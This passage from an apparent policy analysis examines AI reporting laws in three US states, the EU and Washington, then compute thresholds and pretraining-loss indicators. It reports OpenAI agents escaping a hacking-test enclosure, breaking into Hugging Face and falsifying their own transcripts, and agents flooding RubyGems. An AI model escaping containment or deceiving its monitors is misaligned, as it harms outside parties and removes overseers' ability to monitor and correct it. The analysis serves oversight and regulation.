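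Statisticians could still use capability reports to decide what to measure next. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and workers to stop investing in human skills once automation seems likely, even before machines can do the work. If they are right, apprenticeships or training budgets would fall before wages did, and by the time wages fell, fewer people might know how to do the job.

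## What developers must report by law

Premise 4, that results reach people outside the company in time, depends largely on what developers must disclose by law. In the United States, the binding reporting rules come from three states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also has a law, with a lower threshold. The US federal government once required earlier reports than any of these laws do, but now relies mainly on voluntary arrangements.

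### Whom the state laws cover

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. Any company that starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the useful duties apply only to large developers.

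New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same two triggers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, because every leading developer is likely to operate in at least one of them.

The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. The model must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The "single incident" requirement excludes gradual failure. If companies and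 ministries slowly hand their decisions to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, these laws don't require anyone to report it.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training, but none of the three laws requires it to tell the state that training has begun. New York and Illinois do require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statutes require the statement to list company names, addresses, owners and contacts but nothing about the model, although the agencies may be able to ask for more.

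### Reports at release

All three laws require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must list the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses, and any restrictions on use, but it need not include safety test results.

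Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. These summaries are capability reports, but a developer can wait to publish them until the day it releases the model, even if it has used the model internally for months. It can also redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what it removed and why.

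The laws also don't specify any tests. Each large developer must write and follow its own safety framework, which sets capability thresholds and explains how the developer will check for them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) trace this approach to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design the checks and then tries to verify their claims. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds does not break the law even if it turns out to be wrong. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

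Illinois has the most extensive verification requirements. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the first such requirement in the United States. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor checks compliance but does not retest the model. An auditor should therefore notice if a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company that promised a weak test and ran it as described could still pass.

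### Reports on internal use

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are due every three months by default. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule and notify the Office of Emergency Services, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change. This is the only regular report under the three laws from which a government can learn about a dangerous model before the model is released.

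The duty covers "any assessment", so a company that assesses little has little to summarise. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, makes this criticism in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. The safety framework sets some minimum, because it has to cover risks from internal use and the developer has to follow it, but the developer also chose that minimum.

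State laws differ on whether officials may share the internal-use summaries. New York's office may pass them to other government bodies. California's law lets officials forward incident reports to the federal government but, as LawAI notes, doesn't authorize them to share the summaries. The Illinois act has the same gap. Other developers don't receive either kind of report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers should learn of new capabilities and risks at other companies so that they could revise their own thresholds, emergency plans and customer checks.

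### Four kinds of incident

The three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and any frontier developer, large or not, must report one. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results.
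4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every type of reportable incident except deception requires harm to have occurred. A foreign government could steal the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt. If a failure is sudden, the duty to report begins only when the catastrophe does. The deception clause is therefore the only part of the definition that can cover near misses, and it covers only some of them.

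California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have grounds to reasonably believe one has occurred. All three require developers to notify a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The initial report need contain little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer may, but need not, amend its report if it learns more. The public gets an anonymized annual summary, the first of which is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

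### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The Act's preamble notes that companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. The notification is therefore the earliest binding report in force among these regimes. It shows that a large model exists or soon will, but not what the model can do.

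Companies report test results later, through the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments they can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories, including OpenAI, send the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A company that hasn't signed must still evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks, but it can show this in another way.

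Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the drafters wrote this definition for finished AI systems before they added the rules on models, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, a provider could leave a cyberattack unreported if it damaged no physical property and caused none of the other listed harms.

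The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code does the same, and gives signatories five days to send an initial report of such a breach, compared with two days for disrupted infrastructure and ten for a death. Neither document binds a court. The Act's scope leaves a larger gap, because the Act clearly covers models on the EU market, but it is uncertain whether it covers a model that a company keeps for internal use.

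### Washington

The first American duty to report capabilities came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry. Companies had to report their training of the most powerful models, how they protected the weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do dangerous things. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations used in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

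In September 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and extended them to training runs planned for the next six months, so the government could have known about a model before it existed. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

Since then, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary federal framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare doubts how voluntary this is in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three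 weeks. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what companies hand over.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A company that breaks these commitments doesn't violate a reporting statute.

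The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, including laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to its sponsor's summary. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill doesn't make this override depend on its new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would stay blocked, and developers might not have to report to either state or federal authorities.

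The table covers the arrangements that concern reports. Duties in New York and Illinois begin in 2027, except for the Illinois framework and audit requirements, which begin in 2028.

| Regime and status | What the developer reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York, Illinois (binding) | Transparency report; risk results from large developers only | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release | Public | No |
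| California, New York, Illinois (binding) | Summary of any internal-use risk assessment | Large developer uses frontier models internally | Every three months by default | State emergency agency; in New York, the financial services department | No |
| California, New York, Illinois (binding) | Critical safety incident | One of the four kinds | 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | The same agencies, plus the attorney general in Illinois | Yes, except for deception |
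| Illinois (binding from 2028) | Independent audit of compliance | Large developer | Yearly; publication within 30 days of receipt | Public, state agency, attorney general | No |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Notification of a model with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations, reached or expected | Two weeks | European Commission | No |
| EU AI Act (binding) | Serious incident | Death, serious damage or a rights breach; cyber breaches on the Commission's reading | Without undue delay | AI Office | Yes |
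| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Model report with evaluation results | Placing a model on the EU market | By market entry | AI Office | No |
| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce proposal (defunct) | Training plans, security, test results | More than 10²⁶ operations, or a very large cluster | Quarterly under the proposal, looking six months ahead | Department of Commerce | No |
| June 2026 executive order (voluntary) | Access to the model itself | Planned release of a leading model | Up to 30 days before release | US government | No |

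### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the enclosure around a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the case against each element of the state definition of an incident. Only California's law was in force, but the three definitions are identical, so the conclusion should be the same under all of them.

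They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require harm, because nobody had died or been injured and the financial damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining kind was deception.

There were arguments both ways on whether the models had deceived their developer. They had bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they might simply have used every means they could find, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it. Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. LawAI notes that some agents falsified their own transcripts, the records of what they had done, which makes it harder for a developer to monitor them.

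The law also excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a sealed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, the test wasn't designed to show whether the models would attack a real company, so this exclusion probably didn't apply.

They found that the last element, materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The break-in came nowhere near causing mass injury, and although autonomous hacking makes a model's actions more consequential, so does almost any other improvement in its abilities. One could reasonably reply that catastrophic risk under the statute includes unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control, and that the agents had just done both. The clause also requires only evidence of increased risk, with no minimum amount of damage. Still, someone has to argue that one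 break-in is evidence of a higher risk of an event with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses, and someone who works for the developer judges that argument first.

Arnold and Llerena object to this approach because officials often need an investigation to establish whether a model was deceptive or a risk had grown. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but the law requires a report only if the answers are already fairly clear.

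It is also uncertain whether the developer had a duty to report at all, a question their analysis didn't cover. The duty applies only to frontier models, and according to LawAI, public information doesn't show whether the unreleased model mainly responsible was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the incident fell below the mandatory reporting threshold. No court has ruled on the question, but a developer that decides not to report a similar incident can now cite the officials' view. Executive Order N-9-26 has since directed a state agency to recommend amendments to the rule, including a definition that would cover loss-of-control incidents like this one.

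Even a mandatory report would have given the state only the date, a brief account and the fact that the incident involved internal use. It would not have covered how strong the enclosure was, how long OpenAI took to notice the escape, or whether its models had done anything similar before. Much of what the public knows comes from voluntary disclosure and METR's investigation.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. LawAI thinks the event may have fallen under their authority partly by chance. The unreleased model wasn't meant for the market and might not have triggered the duty to report on its own. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, while the episode was under way. If OpenAI had used only unreleased models, it could have argued that the Act didn't apply. OpenAI did not report an episode in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public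 library of software, with hundreds of packages.

### When each report would arrive

Suppose a large developer starts training a model above 10²⁶ operations on 1 January, begins using it internally on 1 June and releases it worldwide on 1 September. Under the 2024 Commerce proposal, the developer would have told the US government about the run by the previous autumn. It would have to notify the EU by mid-January, because it would already know the planned size of the run. A state would receive its first internal-use summary between June and the end of August, if the developer had done an assessment. Federal testers could get access in early August if the developer took part in the voluntary framework. Everyone else might have to wait until 1 September for the results, and incident reports would come only after something had gone wrong.

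If the danger is customer misuse, lead time ends on 1 September, so the internal-use summary and federal access could give a few weeks' warning. If the danger is that the model will escape its developer's control, lead time ends by 1 June, or earlier if the model can reach outside systems during training or testing. Of the reports now required, only the EU notification would reliably arrive before then, and it contains no results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Premise 4 therefore holds partly for misuse after release and hardly at all for a model that becomes dangerous inside the company.

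Developers would have to report even less about some models. If the company never released this one, it would publish no transparency report, and it might not have to tell the EU anything, depending on how far the Act covers internal models. The state summaries would then be the only regular source of information. A well-funded start-up with revenue below $500 million wouldn't have to send those summaries, and it could leave out its test results even when it released a model.

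A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is exempt from all the state duties to report on releases, internal use and incidents, however capable it is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less computing power than that. Those that used more than 10²⁵ operations would still come under the EU's rules once they were on the European market, but a company that kept such a model for its own use might not have to report it to anyone.

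## Training runs and compute as an indicator

All of these reporting laws use training compute to decide which models need attention. They do so because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. If large runs reliably produced the dangerous models and small runs didn't, compute would be close to an ideal early warning.

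### Counting operations

One way to count the operations in a training run is to start from the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week, that comes to:

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations would take one such chip about 530,000 weeks at full speed. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of full speed, 100,000 of them would finish the run in about 13 weeks. Newer chips are several times faster.

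The other method starts from the model. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for every token (a word or word fragment) in the training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. If the model uses only part of its network for each token, only the active parameters count toward this total.

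It is harder to agree on which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and a model's errors, describe pretraining, and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. Lawmakers chose a broader count. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, and California includes reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also favors a broad count, which would include every operation that directly contributes to the deployed model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. The broad count suits current practice better, because developers now get much of a model's ability from reinforcement learning.

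### Notice before the run

A company can estimate the total computing power for a run of this size before it starts, because it must first reserve the chips, choose the size of the model and assemble the data. Erben and colleagues propose that companies notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining. California's definition of a frontier developer already includes one that "intends to use" enough computing power, according to the California Department of Technology, which reviews the definition every year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the department to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders could verify it.

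A report of a planned training run would arrive months before staff could use the model. No capability test can give that much warning, because a test can't be run until the model exists. Data centres give even earlier notice. The research group Epoch AI tracks their capacity, and its *AI scaling* reports that the largest capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An official who knew which data centres a company was building could estimate the largest training run it could do a year later, but not the resulting model's capabilities.

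### A first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, since a huge run can produce a harmless model and a small one can produce a dangerous model. They would use a compute threshold only to decide which models officials should examine, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. Tests track danger better, but they are harder to carry out and come later. A compute threshold also spares small companies from scrutiny, since large runs are expensive.

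Testing only models above a compute threshold can reduce false alarms. Suppose developers train 10,000 models in a year, and two have a catastrophic capability. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If officials tested all 10,000, they would get about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, fewer than two correct ones. If only 100 of the models exceeded the threshold, including both dangerous ones, testing those 100 would catch the dangerous models just as often, with about ten false alarms.

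But if one of the two dangerous models falls below the threshold, nobody will test it, so a better test won't help. The first filter should therefore miss very few dangerous models, even if it raises many false alarms.

According to Heim and Koessler, Hooker warned in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. They replied that this criticism overlooked the limited purpose of a threshold, and that the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. How much time regulators have depends on how fast training methods improve.

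### Checking the figure

Regulators would need to check that a company's declared compute total is right and that it has declared all its training runs. Erben and colleagues discuss comparing the two counting methods, monitoring large computing clusters and protecting whistleblowers.

Inspectors could compare the training compute a company declares with its cloud provider's records. Suppose a company declares 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the size of the model and its training text give the same figure. If the provider's records show enough chip time for 2 × 10²⁶, inspectors would know to ask the company about the difference. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs or slow chips. The provider could supply the chip hours without revealing how the model works.

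Undeclared runs are harder to rule out. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 13 weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, and reliable logs show that 90% of its capacity served customers during those weeks. The remaining 10% could have performed only about 10²⁵ operations, so inspectors could rule out an undeclared run of 10²⁶ on that cluster but not one of 10²⁵. Each time the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by a factor of ten, the share of capacity that inspectors can leave unaccounted for falls by the same factor.

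Anyone monitoring training runs would have to look beyond the best-known AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. An employee who knows about a secret run may be more useful than any measurement of compute, provided the law protects people who report such runs.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

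Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. To estimate how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one ability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that a model's score, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of:

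e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and less than 10²⁵ after about 15 months (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years).

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Central estimates from the three Llama families are about fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues get a central estimate of ninefold if they follow the models with the best training methods instead of those with the highest scores.

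| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Time until the ability needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | Never |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

A single yearly rate may also be too simple. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his made-up example, a design saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. It would therefore be rash to conclude, by extending the table several more years, that anyone with a few chips will be able to build today's best model. The calculation is more reasonable for the single step from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵.

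Even at the threefold rate, a compute threshold written into law would lose much of its meaning within one legislative term. California's yearly review could keep up, but the department can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact.

### Anthropic's disclosure

The 10²⁶ threshold already misses some of the most capable models. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic as adding that many used "considerably less" compute, and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

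The statement covers "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, probably used more. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under the state laws, but it has no duty to report on many of the models that its staff and customers use. A state that receives no report about a model can't tell whether the model is weak or its developer is unusually efficient. The trigger is most likely to miss the companies with the best training methods.

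IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He says Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The recommendation deserves some weight because it seems to go against Anthropic's own interest. On the sixfold estimate, however, lowering the threshold tenfold would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

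McCandlish also says that relying on the compute threshold left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. Outsiders can't check this without a public figure for the training compute of the model involved.

Before the disclosure, outsiders had guessed too high. Nesov had estimated that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now thinks some Opus models used less than 10²⁶ and that he may have been wrong about the number format, the chips' efficiency and the amount of training text. A regulator without access to company records would have to make the same guesses.

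backslashN considers the news bad for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to build dangerous models. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If a model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods became three times as efficient, the next developer would still need 10²⁶ operations. That is true, but the remaining compute requirement only delays the problem unless efficiency stops improving.

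### More ability from the same training run

Ho and colleagues measured better use of training compute. Developers also have ways to add ability that a count of training operations hardly registers.

The first is reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically took about 1% of the operations. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. On an index of ability, however, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. California's count gives an operation in reinforcement learning the same weight as one in pretraining, even if it adds far more ability.

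Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill without repeating its training. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters learns from 10 trillion tokens written by a model with one trillion. Its own training takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. But a model needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, so the larger model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to write the training text. If regulators count those too, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁵, and the small model exceeds the threshold. Neither total includes the operations that trained the large model, although the small one's ability depends on them. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate for a related reason, since the compute of the final run is too little evidence of where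 such a model's ability came from.

The third way to get more out of a model is to spend more computing power when people use it. The model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If it has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt, and 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The user must be able to recognise the right answer, which is often easy in hacking because the break-in either works or doesn't. The training compute is the same whether the model makes one attempt or 100. Somebody with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than its developer's tests suggested, months after the last report on its training.

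### Company totals

Pretraining, reinforcement learning, generating synthetic training text and serving customers all use the same kinds of chips. A company's total computing power therefore limits how much of this work it can do overall, even when we can learn little from the size of any one run. McCandlish similarly says that compute remains an important foundation for AI research but that rules shouldn't focus only on single runs.

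How a developer divides that total may be even more informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate computing power, and Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Suppose a developer moved a fifth of its chips from serving customers to running AI agents that do its research. A government would have good reason to ask what the agents were doing, even though the developer had started no training run and crossed no threshold.

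Comparisons across companies would also help. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers, including the AI labs within Google and Meta, together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. If that continues, a few companies will be able to run many more experiments than anyone else, whatever the size of their largest training run.

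Compute totals have drawbacks as a warning sign. They almost always rise, so no particular level is an obvious cause for concern. If methods improve sixfold in a year, a company can train much better models without buying any chips. The categories are also ambiguous, since a developer could count generating synthetic training text as research, training or use. No binding rule in the three states or the EU requires companies to report these totals. The closest precedent was the rule on very large computing clusters in President Biden's revoked executive order.

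### More models over the line

More models will exceed a fixed compute threshold as training budgets grow, even though improving efficiency lets some capable models stay below it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed such thresholds. They projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about fourfold a year and assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

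| Threshold | Publicly available models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | About 30 | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 2 | 81 (45–148) |

The forecast could be too low because it relies on a database of notable models, which leaves out obscure ones. It could also be too high if outsiders have overestimated other companies' compute as they did Anthropic's.

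An office that receives two notifications can study both models closely. If it receives 81 and only two of the models are dangerous, more than 97% of the notifications are false alarms. Officials would then need a quick way to sort the notifications, or they would start to file them without reading them.

One solution is a compute threshold that rises as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, and that this number will stay fairly steady. Erben and colleagues likewise suggest using compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. But a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus will still be able to do so after 20 better models exist, and by then many more developers may be able to build one like it. A moving threshold would stop covering such models just as they became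 common. It also requires someone to know the size of the largest run, which companies usually keep secret.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge reasons to lower a threshold, which catches efficient models, and to raise it, which keeps the number of cases manageable. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower threshold that Anthropic recommends would cover about twice as many models by the end of 2028. That number would be manageable if crossing the threshold meant sending a short notice and only the models that looked worrying went on to expensive tests.

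### Compute on the five tests

| Test | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | Very good | The developer can report before the model exists |
| Sensitivity | Poor at 10²⁶, and falling | Some leading models are already below it |
| False-alarm rate | High, and rising | Dozens of models may exceed each threshold by 2028 |
| Resistance to manipulation | Fair | Chip records are hard to fake, but developers can shift work outside the count |
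| Ability to act | Good for preparation, poor for restrictions | Officials learn when a model is coming but not whether it is dangerous |

Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts compute to avoid a threshold will usually get a weaker model, which makes evasion self-defeating. That holds if the developer changes nothing else. But a company could stay below the threshold by distilling a larger model, or by starting from a model someone else had published and disputing whether the compute used to train it counts toward its own total. Both are also ordinary ways to save money, so regulators would struggle to tell whether a company was using them to evade the threshold.

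Even a crude notice of a training run lets officials book testers, ask which capabilities the company will check for, and inspect its security before there are any weights to steal. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises a state report that recommends independent testing through all stages of training. Testers could do that only if someone told them when training began, which California's law doesn't yet require.

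## Pretraining loss, capability indices and AI's share of AI research

An official who learns of a large training run knows that a model is coming but not how capable it will be. In autumn 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and METR published three kinds of measurement that better indicate this. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, a capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, and the third kind measures how much of a company's AI research its own models do. These measurements might show that AI progress is speeding up, which would leave less time between any other warning and the harm, but none of them detects a particular danger.

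### What the loss measures

To measure loss, a developer runs the pretrained model on a text it has never seen. For each token, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, L, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that the model gave "really" a probability of 10%, "like" 50% and "chocolate" 2%:

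L = (2.303 + 0.693 + 3.912) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.303

Perplexity is e^L, which is 10 here. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so researchers also call it log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) treats prediction and compression as the same task. A file-compression program can give short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so better predictions make smaller files. Pachocki thinks the many techniques of modern AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. He wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards.

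### OpenAI's figures

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives some of the values. The last two columns are calculated from the loss.

| Models | Loss | Perplexity | Bits needed per token |
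|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | About 0.904 | 2.5 | 1.30 |
| Models that began to solve open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 |

These small differences in loss compound with each token. Over a typical passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about 1.8 million (e^14.4) times as high as a model with a loss of 0.904 does.

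Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.904 to 0.76 would take six and a half years at the earlier rate and 11 months at the later one. The ratio depends on how one fits the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times.

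*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

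The alarming explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, which would make the next systems even better, but there are also more ordinary explanations.

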